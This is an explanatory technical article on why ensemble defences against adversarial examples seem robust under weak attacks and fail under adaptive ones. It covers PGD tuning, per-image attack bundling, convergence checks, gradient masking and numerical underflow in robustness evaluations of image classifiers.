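# Why ensemble defences look robust under weak attacks and fail under adaptive ones

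## What robust accuracy measures, and why a weak attack raises it

An ensemble defence protects an image classifier against adversarial examples by combining several classifiers, or several views of the image inside one classifier, into a single answer. An attacker makes an adversarial example by changing a photograph's pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Ensembles are appealing because one small change seems unlikely to fool several different classifiers at once.

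Many defences against adversarial examples have reported high accuracy under attack, but later tests have often failed to confirm those figures. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including a well-known ensemble method, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the reported figure. Nearly all of the original evaluations had already included adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. The re-tests needed only existing techniques, fitted to each defence. The problem was in how the original evaluations had measured accuracy under attack.

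### The attacker and the perturbation limit

Given a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial example is an image $x'$ close to $x$ for which $f(x') \neq y$. "Close" usually means that each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs from the original by at most a perturbation limit ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 (about 0.031), or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

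Real attackers don't respect such a limit, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it matches real threats badly. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too, and that a precise rule lets experiments refute a claim of robustness.

The set-up must also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its architecture, its weights and, for an ensemble, the rule that combines the classifiers. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may know the training data or be able to query the model. Carlini and colleagues base their case for the white-box assumption on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything but a small, replaceable key is public. Random numbers that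 the defence draws afresh for each prediction count as such a key, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A defence that is robust against white-box attackers is also robust against black-box ones, but the reverse doesn't hold. This matters for the ensemble methods discussed below, some of which are designed to stop black-box attackers.

### The accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy under an attack is the share it still labels correctly after that attack has modified them within the limit. If $A(x_i)$ is the image that attack $A$ makes from test image $x_i$, then over $n$ test images

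$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nominal robust accuracy is this same quantity under the attacks that a defence's authors chose to run. (Some papers write "nominal accuracy" for clean accuracy, an easy thing to trip over in a table.)

What a user of the defence wants to know is the worst-case robust accuracy, the share of test images for which no allowed modification causes an error:

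$$R^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x_i\big].$$

The attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so any image the classifier already gets wrong also counts as an error under attack. Worst-case robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy.

### Why any attack gives only an upper bound

The attacked image $A(x_i)$ is one of the allowed images $x'$. If the model classifies all the allowed images correctly, it also classifies the attacked image correctly, so $R^{*} \le R_A$ for every attack, however weak. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature*, a short technical report on attack software, that a successful attack shows the model can be fooled on that image, but a failed attack doesn't show whether a different attack would have succeeded.

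Checking every allowed image is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so even an attacker who only changes each value by the maximum allowed amount, up or down, has about $2^{3072}$ candidates. Random sampling is not an adequate substitute because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary searching for it may find it.

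The error from a weak attack always makes robust accuracy look higher than it is, and testing on more images doesn't remove it, whereas the sampling error in clean accuracy can go in either direction and shrinks with more images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting gap in loss, $L - \hat{L}$, the model's obscurity to an attack. Here $L$ is the model's average loss at the worst allowed image, and $\hat{L}$ is its average loss at the images the attack finds. Nobody can compute obscurity exactly, but the extra loss found by a stronger attack gives a lower bound.

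Uesato and colleagues used stronger attacks and found that reported robust accuracy was often far too high. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the robust accuracy of a defence called PixelDefend fell from 75% in its original evaluation to below 10%. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, a denoising defence fell from 75% to 0% with a limit of only 2/255. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples made against itself, a method called adversarial training, originally scored 47%, and Uesato and colleagues could establish only that its true robust accuracy is below that. Ranking the two CIFAR-10 defences by their original figures would have put them in the wrong order.

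*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects that worst-case accuracy treats an image with one dangerous modification the same as an image with dangerous modifications on all sides, and so favours defences that protect some images completely over defences that make every image somewhat harder to attack. That description seems right, but an attacker who has the whole model and time to search needs only one dangerous modification.

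### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the common yardstick. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The loss $L$ is low when the classifier gives the true label a high probability, and it rises as that probability falls. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

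The gradient $\nabla_{x^t} L$ gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The sign function keeps the sign of each rate and discards its size. Every pixel may move equally far, so the best use of the per-pixel limit is to move each one the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss.

The step size α sets how far the image moves before the attack computes a new gradient. Clipping then returns any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100 out of 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the same scale. If every gradient step raises the brightness, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and a fifth step to 110 is clipped back to 108.

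The search usually begins at a random point inside the limit rather than at $x$ itself, and a careful tester runs it from several such points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, though isolated points with far higher loss might exist. They tested only single models, some with ordinary and some with adversarial training, and their conjecture depends on the gradient being informative. Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't point towards them, so PGD can fail on a highly vulnerable model.

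PGD developed from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs less computation because it takes a single step of the full size ε. One step works well only if the loss rises in a nearly straight line all the way to the limit. *TRS* (2021), which introduced one of the ensemble methods described below, lists results for both attacks. In its CIFAR-10 tests with ε = 0.02, the same ensemble, trained by an earlier method called ADP, kept 58.8% accuracy under FGSM and 0.1% under 50 steps of PGD.

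### Counting the worst result for each image

Testers usually run more than one attack, and the robust accuracy they report depends on how they combine the results. Suppose a classifier labels ten unmodified images correctly. Attack A fools it on four of them and attack B fools it on three, with one image in both groups.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
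| Attack A | lost | lost | lost | lost | | | | | | | 60% |
| Attack B | | | | lost | lost | lost | | | | | 70% |
| Either | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost | | | | | 40% |

A paper that lists the attacks separately would report robust accuracies of 60% and 70%, and one that gives only the stronger attack's result would report 60%. But an attacker can try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works, which leaves four of the ten images correctly classified, or 40%. Even that is an upper bound, since a third attack might succeed on image 7.

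Goodfellow calls this per-image counting attack bundling, and shows that the usual practice of reporting the minimum accuracy over the attacks can greatly overstate robustness. If ten attacks each fool the model on a different one of ten images, accuracy is 90% under every attack, so the minimum is also 90%, even though the classifier can be fooled on all ten images. With more images and more attacks of this sort, the reported figure approaches 100% while the true robust accuracy stays at zero.

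When a paper reports only the accuracy under each attack, a reader can still bound the combined accuracy. In the example, the attacks caused losses of 40% and 30%, so the combined accuracy was between 30%, if the losses didn't overlap, and 60%, if they overlapped completely. Evaluations should also count each random restart of PGD as a separate attack, so that an image is lost if any restart succeeds.

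### Why ensembles looked promising

The case for ensembles starts from a fact about single models. An adversarial example made against one network often fools another that the attacker never touched. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) traces this observation, called transfer, back to some of the earliest work on the subject, and later researchers found it even between quite different kinds of machine learning. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured it on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with a one-step attack. Images made against a network called Inception v4 gave its relative Inception v3 an error rate of 43.8%, compared with 69.6% for images made against Inception v3 directly. (Both rates include pictures that the network would get wrong without any attack.)

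If several such networks vote, they will tend to fail together. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, picture each member classifier of an ensemble as having its own region of changes that fool it. A change that fools the ensemble has to lie where several of these regions overlap. Training the members to shrink this overlap leaves fewer changes that fool the ensemble, even though every member remains as easy to fool as before. The idea was also attractive because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy considerably, and an ensemble of ordinary, fragile members might avoid most of that loss.

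Four ways of training members to differ recur throughout the literature:

- ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), by Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, rewards members for disagreeing about the wrong classes. All of them should still give the true class the highest score.
- GAL (gradient alignment loss), Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, penalises members whose loss gradients point the same way, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.
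- DVERGE, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, alters images so that one member's internal features match those of an unrelated picture, and trains the other members to label the altered images correctly.
- TRS (transferability reduced smooth) pushes the members' gradients towards right angles and also penalises large gradients in the neighbourhood of each training image, so that the loss surface is smoother.

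Later methods mostly vary these components. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) mentions some that add adversarial training against publicly available models and others that enforce diversity in the members' internal representations.

In a test by Yang and colleagues on ensembles of three small networks, two of three methods, ADP and GAL, hardly reduced the transfer they were meant to reduce. The test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that all members labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues attacked one member at a time with 50-step PGD at a limit of 0.03 and counted how often the result fooled another member. Between DVERGE members, 3% to 6% of successful examples transferred, compared with 60% to 70% between ADP members and more than 80% for one pair of GAL members.

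DVERGE did achieve low transfer of attacks between ensemble members, but it reports that its accuracy under white-box attack was still quite low. Low transfer doesn't guarantee white-box robustness, because a transfer test only takes an image made against one member and tries it on another. A white-box attacker can instead search from the start for a change that harms all the members.

Some geometry shows how little differing gradients need hinder him. Let two members have gradients of equal length at right angles. A short step midway between the two directions raises both losses, each at about 71% of the rate that a step aimed at one member alone would reach. With eight members, all at right angles to each other, the common step still raises every loss at 35% of the full rate. (These figures are for steps of a fixed straight-line length. A per-pixel limit changes the numbers but not the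 point.)

The same 71% turns up in a theorem in *TRS*. It bounds the probability that an example sends two members $F$ and $G$ to the same chosen wrong class:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^{2}}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the members' average losses on clean images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either assigns to the attacker's chosen class. $B$ limits the length of the gradients, $S$ is the largest cosine between them at any input, and β limits how fast a gradient can change as the image changes. The bound holds only while the denominator is positive. Making perfectly aligned gradients ($S = 1$) perpendicular ($S = 0$) lowers the term in brackets from 2 to 1.71, and a large β can outweigh this modest gain.

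The same paper supports this with results for an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients, without the smoothness penalty. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM at ε = 0.02 and 0% under PGD, even at ε = 0.01.

The original tests also focused partly on black-box attackers, who build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer. Kariyappa and Qureshi evaluated GAL only against such attackers. Yang and colleagues were mainly concerned with them too, and used a strict test in which they made 30 adversarial versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. Such figures can be sound measures of robustness to black-box attacks but provide very little information about the worst case.

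### How the members' outputs become one answer

Worst-case robust accuracy is a property of the whole ensemble, including the rule that combines its members' outputs. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) compares the three common rules: averaging the members' probabilities for each class, counting one vote per member for its top class, and summing the members' logits (the raw class scores before conversion into probabilities). ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS all reported their results with averaged probabilities.

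Voting, averaging probabilities and summing logits can give different answers for the same image. Suppose there are two classes, and three members give the true one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01. A majority vote picks the true class by two to one. Averaging gives the true class a probability of only about 0.40, so it picks the wrong class. Summing logits also picks the wrong class, because the third member is so confident. An attacker can therefore defeat both averaging and logit summing here by badly fooling just one of the three members.

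These ensembles are all deterministic, so the same image always gets the same answer. A randomised ensemble instead draws one member at random for each prediction and returns its label. If a modified image fools two of five members and each is equally likely to be drawn, the ensemble is wrong 40% of the time, while a majority vote of the five would always be right. Robust accuracy is therefore an average over the draws, in which each image contributes its probability of a correct answer rather than a 1 or 0. The worst-case attacker knows each member's probability of being drawn, but not which member will be drawn, and picks the modification that makes a correct answer least likely.

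If the ensemble misclassifies an image one time in ten, it has an 88% chance of making at least one error in 20 tries. A tester who marks the image as lost after a single error therefore mistakes chance for a successful attack. Goodfellow's remedy is to run each candidate image through the model many times and keep the one on which the model does worst on average.

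## Running the attack until it stops improving

A PGD run that stops too early still gives a valid upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy, but the bound may be very loose. In the best-documented case, Pang and colleagues reported that an ensemble of three small networks trained with the ensemble method ADP kept 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, at a perturbation limit of 0.01, about a third of the customary 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released weights and reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 0%, mostly by running PGD with larger steps and for longer.

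### Step size, number of steps and starting points

With step size α and $T$ steps, a pixel can move at most $\alpha T$. Pang and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel could move at most ε. A pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the allowed range only if all ten gradients push it the same way. If one pushes it back, it ends 0.8ε from its original value, with no steps left to make up the difference. Such reversals are to be expected, because each pixel's gradient depends on where the other pixels have moved.

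Larger steps leave room for correction, but if they are too large the pixels jump back and forth across the range without settling. The right size depends on the number of steps. *ME-Net* (2019), which proposed an image-reconstruction defence, tried three step sizes in 100-step attacks and found the smallest, 2/255, the most effective, since a long run allows a finer search. With few steps, the greater danger is a step that is too small. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, compared many settings of PGD and found that the attack became much weaker when the step size was too small.

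As a rule of thumb, Carlini and colleagues say that an attack needs more steps when the perturbation limit is larger and fewer when each step is larger. For a limit of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so saving computation is a poor reason to stop early.

The starting point matters because the loss has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near. Restarting from new random points gives the attack more chances to succeed. If a single run has a 20% chance of fooling the model on some image, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of fooling it at least once. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten starting points. In Brendel and colleagues' tests, using one setting instead of eight reduced the attacks' performance by only about 4%,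 but also cutting the repetitions from five to one reduced it by 15% to 19% in total.

Random restarts are an inefficient way to explore, though. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) examined a method that picks each start by pushing the model's outputs in a random direction. The directions that led to successful attacks were very unevenly spread, so many restarts were wasted. Spending the same number of steps on every image is also inefficient, according to the paper, because some images need far more than others.

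Finally, the attack has to keep any image that fools the model along the way. PGD can cross into a region where the model errs and then step out of it again. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the run even when an earlier one had fooled the model. On one defence with a very noisy loss surface, this happened for 23% of the images tested. The attack should instead store the best image so far and return that. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) already counted an image as robust only if no step of any restart had fooled the model.

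### How to tell that the attack has converged

The simplest check is to plot robust accuracy against the number of steps and see whether the curve flattens. Carlini and colleagues suggest one more run with twice as many steps. If accuracy falls further, the first run was too short. They also suggest plotting the loss for a single image. In an attack that maximises the loss, the curve should rise at nearly every step, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

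Pintor and colleagues turned this into a number. Let $\hat{L}^{(t)}$ be the best loss the attack has reached by step $t$ of $n$. Their indicator is the share of the total improvement that came in the last $k$ steps:

$$D = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}\big|}{\max_t \hat{L}^{(t)} - \min_t \hat{L}^{(t)}}$$

They set $k = 10$ and flag an image if $D$ is 1% or more. When they repeated the original ADP evaluation on 100 images, the indicator flagged every one. That result is less informative than it looks, because the attack had only ten steps. The last ten steps were the whole run, so $D$ was bound to equal 1. The more telling result is that raising the number of steps to 100 cut accuracy from 48% to 0%. (Pintor and colleagues used a limit of 0.031, so their 48% and the original 48.4% are not the same measurement.)

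Running an attack for longer lowers accuracy less when the model is robust. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Accuracy was 93.2% after a single run of 40 steps and 89.3% after 20 restarts of 100 steps each, which took fifty times the computation. On their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 50.0% after 7 steps to 45.8% after 20. A careful evaluation should include these declines, but they are small compared with ADP's.

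Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether an attack's path reveals more than whether the attack has finished. The test used three copies of a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. One copy had ordinary training and two had adversarial training, with limits of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule ran 20-step PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per model and recorded the loss at every step, the cosine between successive gradients, and the first step at which the label changed. The loss curves levelled off before the end of the run.

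Under attacks at a limit of 0.1, the two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, and similar accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. At a limit of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably separate strong models from weak ones, but the comparison shows only that behaviour at one limit doesn't predict accuracy at a larger one.

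The result for gradient direction is firmer. At the first step, the average cosine was 0.758 for one model and 0.198 for the other, even though their accuracies at that limit were nearly equal, so steady gradients are not a measure of robustness. The step at which images first failed separated the models most clearly, as expected, because the share of images that never fail is the accuracy under that run. A tester can also use this measure to check the length of the run, which needs to be longer if many images first fail in the last few steps.

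### Warning signs in the original ADP results

Tramèr and colleagues suspected from the ADP paper itself that its attacks had not converged. One reason was that the attacks took only ten small steps. Another was that ADP, which involves no adversarial training, appeared to beat an adversarially trained model by 30.4% to 27.8% at a limit of 0.02. ADP also kept 93.4% clean accuracy and added only about 10% to training time. A defence that outperformed the best-tested method in the field with so little overhead would be a remarkable discovery, yet the paper's main text did not discuss the comparison.

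The two figures come from different attacks, however: 30.4% is ADP's accuracy under PGD, and 27.8% is the other model's under BIM, the basic iterative method. Pang and colleagues' results for the same attack side by side are more mixed:

| Attack, ε = 0.02 | ADP | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 31.0% | 27.8% |
| PGD | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| MIM | 35.9% | 32.7% |

ADP led under two of the three attacks and trailed under PGD. That is still suspiciously good for an ensemble without adversarial training, but less suspicious than the two quoted numbers alone.

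PGD was also slightly weaker than BIM, which is unusual. At a limit of 0.01, ADP kept 46.6% accuracy under BIM and 48.4% under PGD. BIM is PGD started from the unmodified image instead of a random point, and a random start normally helps or makes little difference. The likely explanation is that ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by at most ε, which is just enough to reach either edge of the allowed range from the pixel's original value. With a random start, half the pixels on average begin on the wrong side of that value, more than ε from the edge they need to reach, so ten steps can't get them there.

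The adversarially trained model in the table shows the same reversal, and so did an ordinary ensemble (18.5% under BIM and 23.4% under PGD at 0.01). This suggests that the reversal comes from the attack settings rather than from ADP. Travel distance can't fully explain it, because PGD was far stronger than BIM on MNIST with the same ten steps.

### Why three similar attacks count as little more than one

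Pang and colleagues tested ADP against seven attacks, but three of them, BIM, PGD and MIM (the momentum iterative method), are nearly the same procedure. Each repeatedly moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of a gradient of the loss. PGD changes the starting point, and MIM carries over part of the earlier gradients so that the direction changes less abruptly. All three used ten steps of ε/10. If the steps are too few, or the gradient is misleading, all three are likely to fail on the same images, so counting the worst result for each image lowers the combined accuracy very little.

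A fourth attack, the single-step FGSM, should always do worse than the others and is useful mainly for checking this. The C&W and EAD attacks are more distinct because they look for the smallest change that fools the model, but they must also search for a constant that balances the size of the change against the attack's success. Tramèr and colleagues thought the 1,000 steps allowed for these two attacks were rather few.

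Attacks add useful variety when they start from different points, pursue different objectives or use different information about the model. Carlini and colleagues prefer a few diverse attacks, each tuned to the defence, to many near-duplicates. AutoAttack includes some of this variety in a fixed suite.

### The re-test, change by change

Tramèr and colleagues started from the original evaluation code and strengthened it in stages. Each row of this table adds to the changes above it.

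| Change to the attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| PGD as originally run, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48.4% |
| Steps three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs for each image | 7% |
| Boundary-following attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated a few times | 0% |

Enlarging the steps removed almost half of the reported accuracy without extra computation. With steps of 0.3ε, the attack can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range in four steps, or from one edge to the other in seven, so it has time to reverse direction if the gradient changes sign. Adding more steps let the attack keep correcting pixels as the others changed, and lowered accuracy by another 16 points. The two changes together account for about four fifths of the total fall.

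Running the attack beyond 250 steps made no difference, so by the doubling test it had converged. A tester who stopped there would have reported 10% accuracy in good faith, when the true figure was zero. A flat curve shows that the search from a given starting point has stopped improving, but there may be a higher peak elsewhere. Running PGD three times per image, from different random points, found some of those peaks and lowered accuracy to 7%. The remaining images were hard for PGD in general, so Tramèr and colleagues changed the method for them.

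### Following the boundary inwards

They turned to an attack by Brendel and colleagues, usually called the Brendel–Bethge or B&B attack. PGD starts close to the original image and searches outwards for an error. The B&B attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies, usually far outside the perturbation limit, and works back towards the original while staying close to the model's decision boundary.

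It begins with a binary search along the straight line between the two images to find a point on the boundary, where the true class and a wrong class are tied. Let $g(\tilde{x})$ be the gap between the log-probability of the true class and that of the best wrong class at the current point $\tilde{x}$, so that the boundary is where $g = 0$. The gradient of $g$ gives the direction in which the gap changes fastest. Near $\tilde{x}$ the attack treats the boundary as flat and chooses the step δ that solves

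$$\min_{\delta}\ \|x - (\tilde{x} + \delta)\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\tilde{x}) + \nabla g(\tilde{x})\cdot\delta = 0, \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le r,$$

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. The step brings the largest pixel change down as far as possible while staying on the flattened boundary. The limit $r$ keeps it short enough for the flat approximation to hold. The attack then computes a new gradient and repeats. If it ends within ε of the original on the wrong side of the boundary, the model has lost that image.

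Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to be informative near the decision boundary, and that an attack can get stuck when it crosses regions far from the boundary. This makes sense for a very confident classifier, whose loss may hardly change around the original image but must change where two classes are tied. Their attack relies on gradients, so masking can still affect it.

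Against ADP, Tramèr and colleagues took their starting images from a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 0.15, fifteen times the limit under test, and followed the decision boundary for 20 steps. One run reduced accuracy from 7% to 5%, and repeated runs on the images the model still classified correctly reduced it to 0%. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and only at 0% does the bound have to be exact, because accuracy can't be lower.

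The benefit of adding a second kind of attack varies greatly between models. Brendel and colleagues compared their B&B attack with PGD on 1,000 images for each of six models, choosing perturbation limits at which the best attack would leave roughly half the images correctly classified. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 57.1% under PGD and 57.0% under B&B. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, it fell from 60.1% to 49.1%, and on an undefended ImageNet network, from 51.0% to 37.0%. They ran PGD with five repetitions and a wide search over settings, so even a careful PGD evaluation missed 11 and 14 points of error on the last two networks.

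## Testing whether the gradients are masked

Gradient masking can also make a search level off, and more steps and restarts then make little difference. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients.

A network can learn to mask its gradients without anyone intending it. Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, for networks trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. Such a network can lower its training loss by becoming robust, or by bending its loss surface near each training image so that a single gradient step produces only weak adversarial examples. An Inception v3 network trained this way on ImageNet did the latter. A single-step attack with full knowledge of its weights gave an error rate of 26.6%, while adversarial images made against a different, undefended network gave 36.3%. Its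 gradients were longer on average than those of the ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed in poor directions.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable, and called the effect obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were presented as robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks completely broke six of the seven, reducing their accuracy to 0–9%, and partly broke the other. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the robustness claims made for them held up.

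### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. One is a shattered gradient, which doesn't exist or is wrong because some step in the computation jumps or is numerically unstable. Their example is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 changes nothing, but just past 0.70 the seventh digit flips. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, although enough flipped digits can still change the label. A majority vote has the same fault, since the count stays constant until some member switches its top class.

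Random, or "stochastic", gradients arise when a defence draws new random numbers for each prediction. A gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, switches off neurons at random. Its original evaluation used an attack with a single gradient step. A later attack averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step and corrected a numerical fault, which reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at the usual perturbation limit.

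Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. The gradient at the image is the product of the slopes of all the stages between image and loss. A hundred stages with a slope of 0.5 each give a gradient of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and a hundred with a slope of 1.5 give about $4 \times 10^{17}$. PixelDefend rebuilds the image with a generative network before classifying it, which is a long computation of this kind, and dismisses an attack through the whole system partly for that reason.

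PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so small components weaken the attack only if the computer rounds them to zero, which erases their sign.

### How rounding removes the gradient

Attacks usually maximise the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. The classifier computes the probabilities from the logits $z$ with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the loss at the image is then

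$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself with a force proportional to its own probability.

Suppose the right class leads every other class by 110 logits. Each wrong class then has a probability of about $e^{-110}$, or $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. Every term in the sum is then zero, and so is the gradient for every pixel. PGD adds α times the sign of the gradient at each step, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image never changes. An attack that starts from the original image returns that image, however many steps it runs. On a test set where every correctly classified image has such a lead, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at any perturbation limit.

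A random start helps only if the random point brings the lead below about 104 logits, because above that the gradient rounds to zero. With exact arithmetic, the same attack would run normally, since the tiny gradient would still have the right signs.

Some of the information disappears much earlier, at a lead of roughly 17 logits. The true class's probability then rounds to exactly 1, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. Standard software computes the gradient for the true class's logit as $p_y - 1$, so it becomes zero. The attack can still raise the wrong classes' logits, but it has no gradient for lowering the true class's logit.

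Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, ran into this error in networks that had no defence at all. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper, an easy task on which networks become extremely confident. For one filled bubble, a network called ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The lead of 98 was enough to make the second probability zero, and the gradient with it. For a similar-looking bubble with a lead of 37, the gradient survived. (A lead of 98 falls a little short of 104. The likely explanation is that the calculation discarded numbers below about $10^{-38}$, which the 32-bit format can hold only at reduced precision. The critical lead is then about 87.)

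For a ResNet-20 trained only on hard labels, the first PGD gradient was zero on all 1,000 images tested. The next test used Auto-PGD, which sets its step sizes automatically, with a perturbation limit of 255/255. This limit lets the attacker change every pixel to any value. Accuracy still stayed at 100% when the attack used the cross-entropy loss, but it was 0% with a loss that avoids the exponentials.

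Some defences produce such leads as a side effect of how they train. In their 2020 re-test, Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that replaces the usual training loss with one based on distances to fixed class centres. Its top logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change the predicted labels, but it lowered the accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, which shows that numerical problems had weakened the attack. Attacking the distances directly reduced accuracy to less than 0.5% on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

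### Losses that avoid the exponentials

The simplest repair is a margin loss, which comes from the C&W attack and also goes by the names C&W loss and hinge loss:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

This margin is positive exactly when the classifier errs. Its gradient involves only two logits and no probabilities, so it is as easy to use when one logit leads the other by 110 as when it leads by 1. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR), which AutoAttack uses, divides this margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged. DLR needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues, who had two classes, used only the numerator.

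Both losses ignore most of the wrong classes. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the cross-entropy loss and rescales its input. The method multiplies all logits by $c = t/(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})$, where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two largest, so that the leading class is ahead by exactly $t$. It treats $c$ as a constant when computing the gradient. An earlier version set $t = 1$, but the 2025 paper chooses $t$ to make the gradient as large as possible, because rounding error has a fixed upper bound and is therefore a smaller share of a larger gradient. For an image the model still classifies correctly, the most important part of the gradient is proportional to $c(1 - p_{(1)})$, where $p_{(1)}$ is the leading class's probability after rescaling, and the method chooses $t$ at each step to maximise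 this.

With two classes, the best $t$ satisfies $t = 1 + e^{-t}$, which gives about 1.28. The factor is then less than 4% larger than at $t = 1$, which fits the very small gains of the new version over the old one. Nearly all the benefit comes from removing very large leads.

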